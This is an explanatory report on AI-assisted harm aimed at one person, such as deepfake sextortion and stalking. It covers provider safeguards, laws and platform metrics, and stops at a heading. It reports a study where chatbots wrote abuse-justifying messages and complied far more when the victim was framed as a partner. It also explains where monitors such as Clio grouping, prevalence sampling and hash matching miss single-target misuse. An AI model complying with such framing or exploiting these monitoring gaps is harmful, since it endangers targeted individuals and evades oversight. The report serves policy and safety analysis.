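# AI-assisted harm aimed at one person, and why safeguards built for mass distribution miss it

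## What one-to-one harm is and where AI enters it

Some people use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, to hurt others. Much of the public worry is about harm that reaches a large audience, such as a fake video of a politician that two million people watch. The same kind of software can also turn a teenager's holiday photo into a fake nude, which someone then sends only to that teenager, demanding money to keep it private. Platforms often track prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content, and an image seen by two people barely changes it.

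The teenager's case is an example of one-to-one harm, which is deliberate harm aimed at one person, or a few named people, that needs no wider audience to succeed. Stalking, blackmail, harassment of a named person and fraud written for a single victim are all forms of it. Reach, the number of people who see a piece of content, is a poor guide to how serious these harms are.

### Where the category ends

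In *SoK*, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories about online hate and harassment and sorted attacks partly by whom the attacker means to reach. Covert tracking works best if nobody notices it, including the target. Bullying can work even if only the target sees it. Impersonating someone to ruin their reputation works only if other people believe the impersonation. They put disinformation in a separate class because the people behind it want to change as many minds as possible and don't much care whose.

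Mass scammers are somewhat indifferent to who their victims are. They send the same lure to thousands of people and take money from whoever responds. A public deepfake needs viewers to do its harm. In one-to-one harm, the offender tailors the approach to a particular person and needs neither a large pool of targets nor an audience.

Motive doesn't reliably separate one-to-one harm from mass harm. Thomas and colleagues contrast harassers, who want to hurt or control someone, with profit-seeking criminals, who need many victims to make a profit, and argue that security teams built their defences almost entirely against the criminals. Blackmail doesn't fit this division well, because a stranger who wants money and an ex-partner who wants control can send the same image to the same person.

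Some cases combine one-to-one harm with publication or scale. Sextortion is blackmail by threatening to release sexual images, real or fabricated, and Thomas and colleagues classify it as leaked content, which involves an audience. But the blackmailer only needs the victim to believe in that audience, and if the victim pays, perhaps nobody else ever sees anything. If the offender does send the images to the victim's parents and employer, it still counts as one-to-one harm, because three or four people chosen for their connection to the victim are enough to cause it. An ex-partner who uploads a video to a public site is harder to classify, because the aim is personal but safeguards built for publication can help from the moment of upload. A scam ring that conducts hundreds of separate fake romances is a mass operation, though each victim experiences a private betrayal. Because the ring repeats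 itself, investigators have a pattern to find.

### Recognised harms, poorly counted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, lists four ways fake content has harmed individuals: defamation, psychological abuse and bullying, fraud, and blackmail. Of these, only defamation inherently needs an audience.

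It is much less clear how often these things happen. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than population surveys. In one such database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, monthly reports about AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. That rise could reflect more abuse, more people looking for it, or both. Databases also include only cases that somebody disclosed, and victims of fraud or abuse often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. One-to-one harm is probably the kind most likely to be missing from them. The much-quoted estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic has a related weakness, because it describes only videos that researchers could find online.

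In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This figure leaves out anyone who never learned of the images.

One-to-one harms are older than the AI tools used to commit them. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018, and 7% reported online stalking and 6% said someone they knew had broken into one of their accounts. It is therefore useful to ask which parts of these existing practices AI changes.

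### Five steps

A typical case has five steps: choosing a target, gathering facts, making the material, delivering it, and pressuring the target or repeating the attack. Some offenders skip steps. For example, an abusive husband doesn't need to choose a target and already knows most of the facts.

An offender who wanted sexual images for blackmail once had to get them from the victim or the victim's devices, or spend hours with photo-editing software. In *Traces of Abuse*, Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence that four kinds of image-based sexual abuse leave behind before and after generative AI, and point out that any ordinary photo is now enough. That makes almost everyone a possible victim. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, heard the same from the 43 online-safety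 experts who attended their workshops in 2024 and early 2025. Some described a shift from celebrities towards teachers and schoolchildren. These are the impressions of experienced people, and the workshops did not count cases.

**Gathering facts.** A model can collect public information about a person and use it to write to them. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example of spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one recipient using facts about that person. In the example, a model drew on an AI-written profile to invite a researcher to collaborate. Recruiters, journalists and people going on first dates also look people up, so the request is dual-use, meaning that a harmful and a harmless user might word it in the same way.

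**Making the material.** AI changes this step most. A nudification tool turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, and voice cloning imitates a person's speech. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A chatbot can draft a threat or a declaration of love, even in a language the offender doesn't speak.

AI matters less in delivering the harm, because the offender still needs an account and a way to reach the victim. Wyss and colleagues find that AI has barely changed the sending of unsolicited sexual pictures, because the best clues to the sender come from the act of sending.

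**Pressing or repeating.** The offender demands money, more images, or silence. Wyss and colleagues know of no way AI has changed the payment request itself. But according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an offender can generate a new version after a platform removes the old one, and the victim may have to prove that it is fake and pursue its removal again.

The table shows who could notice each step and what they would miss. The AI provider column covers the company that runs the model, so it doesn't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

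| Step | AI provider | Messaging platform | Bank | Offender's phone, if police search it | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Usually nothing | Perhaps a search or contact request, but no purpose | Nothing | Browsing history and saved photos, but not always a motive | Usually nothing |
| Gathering facts | Questions about a named person, but not the reason for them | Perhaps profile visits, but no purpose | Usually nothing | Notes and screenshots, but not what the offender deleted | Usually nothing |
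| Making the material | Prompts, uploaded photos and results, but not consent or where the file goes | Nothing | Perhaps a payment for a tool, but not its use | Software, source photos and copies, but little if the work happened elsewhere | Nothing |
| Delivering it | Nothing, unless the offender asks for wording or a translation | Who contacted whom, but not the content if encryption hides it | Nothing | Sent messages and saved logins, but not the effect on the victim | The message, but often not the sender's identity or the tool |
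| Pressing or repeating | Requests for new drafts or versions, but not replies the offender never pastes in | Repeated contact and any report from the victim, but not encrypted threats | A transfer, but not the threat behind it | Much of the exchange, but not copies held by others | The demands and the damage, but not whether other copies exist |

These gaps make each other worse. An AI service may hold the offender's prompts, images and internet address, but Wyss and colleagues note that investigators must usually identify a suspect before they can find out that those records exist. The messaging service WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. The company can see who is messaging whom once it has identified a problem. Its example of a problem is an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute, but a blackmailer with one victim will look like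 any other persistent contact.

Banks see very little beyond the payments. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, has given them a list of warning signs for sextortion payments. It also reports that people who pay for illicit AI-generated content often use virtual currency or prepaid cards, which they may believe keep them anonymous.

Even full access to an offender's chats leaves out much of what happened. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network's routine as the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (stirring emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). People in the network used ChatGPT for all three. Yet OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and it could not verify the losses the scammers mentioned in their conversations.

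### How a provider watches for misuse

Providers mostly rely on the model's own refusals, on classifiers, on account records and on human reviewers.

Having a model refuse harmful requests requires little from the provider and stops some harm before it starts, but whether a model refuses depends heavily on the model and the wording. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested six chatbots in December 2025. They wrote 320 fictional scenarios of digital abuse, such as tracking or threatening a woman, put each in five wordings, and asked every chatbot for a first-person message justifying the abuse. Mistral Small, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 Next and DeepSeek Chat refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them.

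The researchers then ran 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the description of the victim. Describing the victim as a wife, girlfriend or other partner, rather than a stranger or bare acquaintance, made the two stricter models comply 4.4 and 10.8 times as often. Because the pairs favoured scenarios in which models had already complied, the multiples are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in ordinary use. All six models are now old, but the weakness matters for one-to-one harm because the offender is often a partner. A user refused by one chatbot could also have tried another.

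Classifiers are separate programs that score text, an image or an account for how likely it is to break a rule. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once alongside its Claude chatbot, each built to detect a particular kind of violation. A high score can add cautionary instructions to the model mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. To find child sexual abuse material, Anthropic uses hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with a stored list of known images and so misses newly generated fakes. Developers also have to decide which harms need a classifier, and Bengio and colleagues observe that their published safety frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance.

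Account records let a provider look beyond one message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) argues that a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern across conversations does not. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level trouble. This could in principle detect a months-long fixation on one woman, but Anthropic says it uses the technique for computer-use tools and harmful cyber activity, and its examples of what it catches are automated influence operations and "other large-scale misuses". It also compares accounts with typical usage to find unusual spikes in activity, which someone with a single victim may never cause.

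Human review is the last step. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, then dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. They can judge context that software misses, but only in the cases that reach them, and most of those presumably come from automated flags. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also describes reports from users and outsiders, but a victim who has received a fake image may not know which company's model made it.

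### Measuring a detector

Three numbers describe how well any misuse detector works. Suppose 10 of a provider's 100 conversations involve misuse. Its detector flags 17 conversations, of which 8 involve misuse and 9 are innocent.

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the detector catches: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags: 9 out of 90, or 10%.
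- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real: 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

So a detector that catches most misuse and clears most innocent people can still be wrong about more than half of the people it flags. This depends on the base rate, which is how common the misuse is. The 10% assumed here is generous, and precision gets much worse when misuse is rarer.

Companies seldom publish the figures outsiders would need to calculate a safeguard's false positive rate or recall. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The reversals are at best a minimum count of mistaken bans, because most banned users never appealed and some of them may have been innocent. Dividing reversals by bans therefore doesn't give an error rate. Calculating the false positive rate would require the number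 of innocent accounts that Anthropic checked, and calculating recall would require an estimate of the misuse it never caught. The ban total also covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, with no separate figure for users who targeted one person.

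## Which laws depend on publication or mass scale

AI companies adopted most of the checks described so far voluntarily. The law can add offender liability, which punishes a person for what they did, and provider duties, which require a company to act whether or not anyone ends up in court. Those duties can include assessing risks, offering a way to report abuse or taking an image down.

The case of James Strahler, from Columbus, Ohio, shows how a country can have many laws that impose liability for harm but few that impose a duty to prevent it. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days, including threats of sexual assault and AI-made pictures of her having sex with male relatives. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone,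 according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and he went back to stalking. More women came forward in June, the FBI took over the case, and in September 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years.

He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing "digital forgeries", the legal term for realistic sexual fakes of a real person. The forgery offence was new and carries at most two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child, so most of the 15 years presumably comes from the other charges. The new law did not require the companies behind those hundred or so tools to look out for someone like him.

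### Laws that turn on publication

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) governs companies that carry or store what their users post. Many of its heavier duties apply only to "online platforms", which store users' content and disseminate it to the public. The preamble describes dissemination to the public as making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of persons". Email and private messaging don't meet that description because the sender picks a finite set of recipients.

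Content can count as public even if nobody looks at it. On a strict reading, a group of 5,000 people is private if an administrator approves each member, while an open channel with three followers is public. *Group chats under the DSA*, ILP Lab's study for the Dutch regulator, treats whether a group is public or private as the core legal question for Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and it also considers other readings.

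Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU form a separate tier and have to assess and reduce the risks their service creates, according to a European Parliament summary. The threshold is based on how many people use the service, not how many see an image, so in principle a very large service could owe duties about harms that happen one victim at a time. ChatGPT has passed 45 million EU users, and some legal scholars argue that it belongs in this tier because it works as a search engine and also stores what users give it.

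The part of the Digital Services Act most useful to a single victim applies no matter how few people see the material. Every hosting service, meaning one that stores users' content, must let "any individual or entity" report material they consider illegal. The preamble's examples of illegal content include online stalking and the unlawful sharing of private images. But a messaging service may count as a "mere conduit", which only passes content along and doesn't owe this duty. The person reporting must also say where the material is, which is easy for a web page. But a victim can't give the location of her stalker's conversation with a chatbot, because she has never seen it and probably doesn't know it exists.

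Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (Directive 2024/1385) requires member states to criminalise making sexual images of a person, real or manipulated, "accessible to the public" without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Producing a fake counts only if the offender then makes it public, so a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and sends it to her alone has not committed this offence.

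If he sends it to her parents and her boss, the answer is less clear. The preamble describes "accessible to the public" as "potentially reaching a number of persons", and three people might be enough. The adopted text has a stricter test, based on whether people can join without approval, but it belongs to a different offence, incitement to violence or hatred. Some campaigners nevertheless argue that this test excludes WhatsApp chats and closed groups from the Directive altogether. Courts will have to settle the point, which may take a while because member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the Directive into national law, according to EUbusiness. Until then, victims depend on their own country's existing laws. *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* points out that many European criminal codes do not yet cover sexual deepfakes.

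The American law in Strahler's case, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has a similar problem because it does not define "publish". The Act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image or digital forgery of an identifiable person without consent, subject to further conditions. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), notes that a court using the dictionary meaning could decide that sending an image to one other person by email or direct message is not publishing. At least one federal court has read publishing to include Twitter's direct messages, but that case concerned a different section of the statute, and the appeal court affirmed it on other grounds. American judges may also resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

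Both laws treat threats separately from publication, which matters for blackmail because the threat can be entirely private. Under the Directive, the offender must be trying to coerce the victim into doing, accepting or refraining from something. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers threats made only "to create mental distress", with up to 18 months in prison if the image is a fake of an adult. But under both laws, the offender must threaten to commit the publication offence. A man who threatens to show a fake only to his victim's husband could argue that he never threatened to publish anything. If he also demanded money, an ordinary blackmail charge would be safer.

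Since 19 May 2026, the American law has also required a "covered platform" to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which don't include newly generated variants. The definition of a covered platform mentions messages but excludes email. Guidance from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty, lists messaging services among those that may be covered and says people without an account can also request removal. That reading is generous to victims of private abuse, but the statute provides for requests about images "published on the covered platform", so the argument about what counts as publishing could arise here too.

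This duty does little to stop people from making fakes. The day after it took effect, the FTC (2026) drafted a template warning letter, apparently for nudification services. The only violation listed in the letter is failing to give people a way to request removal.

### Private messages and chatbots in the UK

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where even one other user may encounter content that a user has posted or sent, so it covers private messages. It exempts email, SMS, MMS and live one-to-one audio, but not one-to-one video calls.

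Companies covered by the Act have to assess the risk of specific crimes on their services. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), a survey of those risks by the regulator, Ofcom, has chapters on stalking, coercive control, intimate image abuse and fraud. Ofcom observes that fraudsters and groomers often meet a target in a public forum and then move the conversation to private messages, which are sometimes encrypted. It concludes that regulation can't concentrate on the largest services, and that the size of a service "does not dictate the level of risk". The EU's 45-million-user tier takes nearly the opposite approach, although EU law also has duties for smaller services.

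Under the British duties, a messaging company has to consider stalkers and deal with reports of them, but Ofcom can't use its codes of practice to recommend software that scans private messages to find them. Ofcom has a separate power for child sexual abuse material.

A private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside the Act because the person isn't sharing anything with another user. The Act does apply if the chatbot searches across websites, lets users share content or custom bots with each other, or produces pornography. A simple chatbot does none of these things, so the Act may not cover it when a man uses it to draft threats, even if he later pastes them into a messaging app that the Act covers. In February 2026 the government announced that it would put all chatbot providers under the Act's illegal-content duties through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill.

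### Laws that count casualties

Newer laws aimed at developers of the most capable AI models set a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original text set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, but legislators later amended it to match California's.

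Suppose a man spends a year using a chatbot to track his former wife. It helps him write 400 messages, he talks her out of $300,000 in savings, and he then puts her in hospital. He has caused one serious injury, and the law requires at least 51. The money she lost is 0.03% of the financial threshold. If 60 other men did the same to 60 other women, the combined harm still wouldn't qualify, because these would be 61 separate incidents.

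The stalker's case also fails another part of California's definition, which requires the model to help create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The serious crimes include extortion and theft by deception, but the stalker's use of the chatbot falls outside the definition because he supervises it closely.

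Some of California's incident-reporting rules have no mass threshold. A developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is hurt. But this rule does not cover a chatbot that follows a stalker's instructions, because the model is still under control.

Legislators wrote these laws with weapons and large cyberattacks in mind, so it would be odd to blame the laws for missing stalking. But they still affect what companies write down. A developer can fully describe how it handles catastrophic risk without mentioning users who target one person.

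### Laws that need no audience

The laws that apply to offenders mostly cover one-to-one harm. In England, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, and fraud can consist of a single false statement made dishonestly for gain. Neither crime requires a third person to know about it. Stalking laws usually require repeated conduct, but all of it can be private and aimed at one person.

The same EU Directive that requires publication for image abuse does not require it for some other offences. Article 6 covers "repeatedly or continuously placing a person under surveillance" by technological means, where serious harm is likely. Article 7 covers repeated threats against a person and, separately, the unsolicited sending of images of genitals. Because the wording doesn't specify whose genitals, it might cover a fake nude sent only to the woman it depicts. However, the preamble presents the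 offence as "cyberflashing", and a court could well decide that the drafters didn't intend to cover such images.

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if no one shares it. But police may learn that the image exists only if the offender sends it to someone or they search his phone for another reason.

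Fewer laws impose duties on providers without an audience test. One is the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, which was added to the AI Act and began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban targets the tool, so it applies whether or not a user posts the result.

Duties to report child sexual abuse material can also apply to a conversation between one user and a machine. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that companies offering AI companions must report such material, including newly made material. American companies must report what they find to a national clearing house. However, of the four companies that eSafety questioned about July to September 2025, two, Chai and Nomi, did not state that they reported the material to any authority. Nomi relied on a seven-day suspension for users who repeatedly asked for such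 material.

Legislators can write a duty that covers private use of AI, and they have done so mainly for sexual images and for children.

### Why lawmakers want an audience

One reason some laws depend on publication is the privacy of correspondence. A company responsible for every private message has a strong incentive to read them all. The Digital Services Act rules out any "general obligation to monitor" what users send or store, and separate EU rules cover scanning private messages for child abuse material.

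In the United States, free speech is probably the harder constraint. Cole describes an August 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home, provided they don't depict a real child. The defendant still faced charges for producing and distributing them. The exception for real children suggests that a law about fakes of identifiable people would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, but American courts treat what someone keeps at home differently from what they distribute.

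Laws aimed at tools face a related objection. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps or xAI but still thinks the law is "ridiculously overbroad". Cole notes that online speech advocates have similar complaints about removal duties, because they expect people to misuse the 48-hour deadline to get lawful material taken down.

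The Digital Services Act excludes some services from its platform rules expressly to avoid imposing "overly broad obligations" on companies. The standard example is a newspaper with a comments section. Few people would want the newspaper to do the same compliance work as a social network.

The Directive's reason is based on the harm itself, in that technology allows "easy, fast and wide-spread amplification" of abuse. This is a good argument for punishing publication more severely, but a much weaker one for leaving out private cases, because a woman who receives a fake nude of herself from a man who knows her address may be in more danger than one whose fake is on an obscure website.

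Privacy is a strong argument against compulsory scanning, but companies can do a lot without scanning. They can test whether a chatbot helps with stalking, give outsiders a way to report a user, keep records of serious cases and have someone competent read the complaints. The UK already imposes duties on private messaging services, though its codes cannot require them to scan private messages. The free speech and cost arguments still apply to these lighter measures, but much less strongly.

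### Where the gap is

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot to work out from a woman's posts when she leaves the gym, and then to write messages that will frighten her. Once he acts on the answers, he may be guilty of stalking or harassment almost anywhere. For the chatbot's provider, however, the nudification ban and the American removal duty are irrelevant because no image is involved, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover this harm because it isn't catastrophic. The Digital Services Act may apply to parts of the service, but it doesn't require the provider to look for him. Whether the British rules apply depends on what else the chatbot can do. Lawsuits over a company's failure to warn a victim may eventually create a duty that legislators haven't created.

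The largest real gap seems to be text-based help from a general chatbot in harming an adult. A smaller gap concerns a single fake image sent to the person it shows, with no threat and no repetition. England and Wales criminalize making such an image. Whether EU law or US federal law covers this case depends on wording that courts have yet to interpret, though the laws of individual EU countries or US states may go further.

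The last column of the table applies each law to that smaller case, in which someone sends an adult woman a fake nude of herself in one private message that no one else receives.

| Law | Trigger | Who is responsible | Does it cover the single private message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, platform duties | Dissemination to the public, with a further tier above 45 million monthly EU users | Online platforms; the top tier also includes search engines | No |
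| EU Digital Services Act, reporting channel | Storing users' content | Hosting services | Only if the messaging service counts as a host |
| EU Directive 2024/1385, Article 5 | Making an image accessible to the public, or threatening to do so as coercion | Offender | No, unless it carries such a threat |
| EU Directive 2024/1385, Articles 6 and 7 | Repeated surveillance or threats; unsolicited images of genitals | Offender | Possibly, depending on what the image shows |
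| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, publication | Knowingly publishing | Offender | Unsettled |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, threats | Threatening to publish | Offender | Only if it carries such a threat |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | A valid request from the person shown | Covered platforms | Perhaps on a messaging service, never by email |
| UK Online Safety Act | Content that another user may encounter | User-to-user services; search services have their own duties | Yes on a messaging app; email, SMS and MMS are exempt |
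| England and Wales, creation offence | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image without consent | Offender | It covers making the image, whether or not he sends it |
| EU nudification ban | Offering a prohibited kind of AI tool | Companies supplying the tool | It covers the tool, not the message |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large AI developers | No |
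| Blackmail and fraud offences | A demand with menaces, or a dishonest lie for gain | Offender | Only if it contains one |
| Stalking offences | Usually repeated conduct | Offender | Rarely by itself, but it can be part of a pattern |

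## How platforms and AI companies measure harm

Few laws require companies to look for one-to-one harm, so what they find depends largely on what they choose to measure. Several common measures give more weight to harm that spreads or repeats. In some cases, this weighting results from how the measure is calculated, so extra staff or better software wouldn't change it. In others, the company could change it by setting different priorities.

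### Counting views

Facebook (2019) wrote that it tracks prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, because "the way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen." The company, now called Meta, describes prevalence as its most important metric in the *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Meta's *Sharing results* now defines it as an estimate, given as a percentage, of how often people see violating content on Facebook and Instagram. YouTube publishes a similar figure for videos, called the Violative View Rate in Google's *Transparency Report*.

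Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, calculates prevalence every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received that day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Each item therefore counts in proportion to its number of views.

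Suppose a platform has 10 billion views in a day. One fake video of a politician gets 2,000,000 of them, and 500 people each receive a blackmail message that nobody else reads. That makes 2,000,500 violating views, or a prevalence of 0.020005%. Removing the video before anyone watched it would have cut violating views by 99.975%, but all 500 people would still have received their blackmail messages. Stopping the 500 blackmailers instead would have cut prevalence from 0.020005% to 0.02%. Meta publishes prevalence to two decimal places, so the published figure would have been 0.02% either way.

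Companies can't check every view, so they estimate prevalence from a sample. A random sample of 10,000 of those 10 billion views each day would include one of the blackmail messages about once every five and a half years. To find more rare violations, Pinterest samples more heavily from items that a classifier scores as risky. It then corrects for this oversampling when it calculates prevalence, because the published figure is meant to reflect what users saw. A reviewer might find a blackmail message this way and act on it, but on average the message would still add only one view to the estimated total.

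Labelling errors make low prevalence even harder to measure. Pinterest uses an AI model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent content, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. In the example above, with the video gone, the prevalence measured with the same model would be about 0.1% whether 500 people were being blackmailed or none were.

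Personal abuse is also hard for a stranger to recognise. "See you at your mum's on Sunday" is a friendly message unless the woman who receives it has moved there to hide from the sender. When Facebook first published figures for bullying and harassment, it estimated that people saw such content 14 to 15 times in every 10,000 views, according to Reuters' *Facebook gives estimate of bullying, harassment on its platforms for first time* (2021). The figures covered only cases that the company could judge without extra information such as a user's report, as Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021) notes. A year later, Meta (2022) put the Facebook figure at 8 in 10,000. The drop may well reflect less bullying that an outsider can identify, but it is very weak evidence about bullying that an outsider would miss.

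Meta's definition doesn't specify whether private messages count as views. If they don't, the 500 messages add nothing to prevalence at all.

For public posts, prevalence is a sensible measure. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is "far worse" than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Measuring prevalence also catches material that user reports miss, since people seldom report what they went looking for. Dobi and colleagues find only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports at Pinterest, and treat the two as complements. For blackmail, the victim's report is probably worth far more than the prevalence sample.

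### Matching known images

Hash matching has a different limitation. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With the strictest kind, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so matching finds only exact copies. Companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, giving 64 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the program counts how many of the 64 digits differ. If only a few do, it treats the pictures as the same. Commercial systems are more elaborate, but they also compare a new file with a stored list.

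A hash-matching program can recognise an image only after somebody has found it, confirmed what it shows and added its hash to a list. If a blackmailer makes a new fake from a teenager's holiday photo, the fake won't be on any list. It might resemble the original closely enough to match, but nobody adds innocent holiday photos to a list of abuse material. Image matching also can't detect a written threat.

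Hash matching depends on an image being sent repeatedly, whatever the size of the audience. It works as well on a known abuse image in a private message as on a public page, provided the service can read the message. If people upload the same picture 10,000 times, hash matching could stop 9,999 of those uploads after someone lists the first. It can't stop a picture that an offender makes for one victim and sends once, because the picture isn't on a list when it is sent. A victim who has a copy can sometimes get its hash onto a list, which helps if the offender later tries to post it.

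### Looking for spread and coordination

Investigators who study propaganda need to decide which campaigns deserve attention. The scale that Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed for this purpose ranks influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public debate, by how far they spread:

| Category | What the operation has done |
|---|---|
| One | Stayed in one community on one platform |
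| Two | Reached several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| Three | Reached several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Got coverage in mainstream media |
| Five | Got amplification from celebrities, politicians or similar figures |
| Six | Triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence |

Ben Nimmo designed the scale so that researchers could compare influence operations using evidence available from the moment of posting. Ranking a blackmailer poorly isn't a flaw in the scale, because blackmail isn't an influence operation. The top category makes an exception for severity by including operations that call for violence, even if they hardly spread.

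The scale also measures some influence operations poorly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral, and the operator seemed to prefer slow, sustained contact. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that work by building relationships. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds with a framework that includes individual conversations between people and AI. If virality is a poor guide to harm even in propaganda, it must be a worse one for a fake romance with a single target. A man who harasses his former girlfriend may also leave investigators only one account to find, rather than the more than 100 linked accounts the political business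 left.

Looking for high-volume abuse can still help individual victims indirectly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records the removal of more than 344,000 ads for nudification apps between November 2025 and January 2026. Each ad might have led someone to make a fake nude of a classmate, and Meta could remove it without knowing anything about the victim. Removing ads works when offenders depend on a product that needs advertising, but it does much less when they use a general chatbot they already have for work.

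### Summaries that leave out individuals

AI companies have a problem that social networks mostly don't, in that nearly everything their users do is private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. For research, it works roughly like this:

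1. The system takes a random sample of conversations. One sample in the paper contained a million.
2. Claude summarises what each user wanted in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details.
3. A program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
4. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
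5. Claude reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. Claude checks the descriptions, and the system removes any that might identify a person or a small organisation.
7. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings so that staff can browse them.

The paper doesn't give the minimum group size. It also omits the number of groups, because someone could use that number to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

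Suppose that one man has 400 conversations with Claude about his former wife. If they are similar enough to form their own group, the system discards that group, however many conversations it contains, because they all come from one account. More likely, the sample includes only a few of them. The grouping method places every conversation in a group, so his might end up among hundreds of ordinary requests for help writing to an ex. Claude then reads 50 randomly selected summaries from the group and gives it a title, with instructions to reflect most of them "rather than reflecting only one or two". The title will be something accurate about difficult break-ups, but readers won't learn about him from it.

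This design protects privacy. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. A description detailed enough to show that a man is pursuing a particular woman could expose her as well as him.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies. This is good for privacy, but it means even more people would have to misuse Claude in the same way before a study showed it.

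### What changes in a safety investigation

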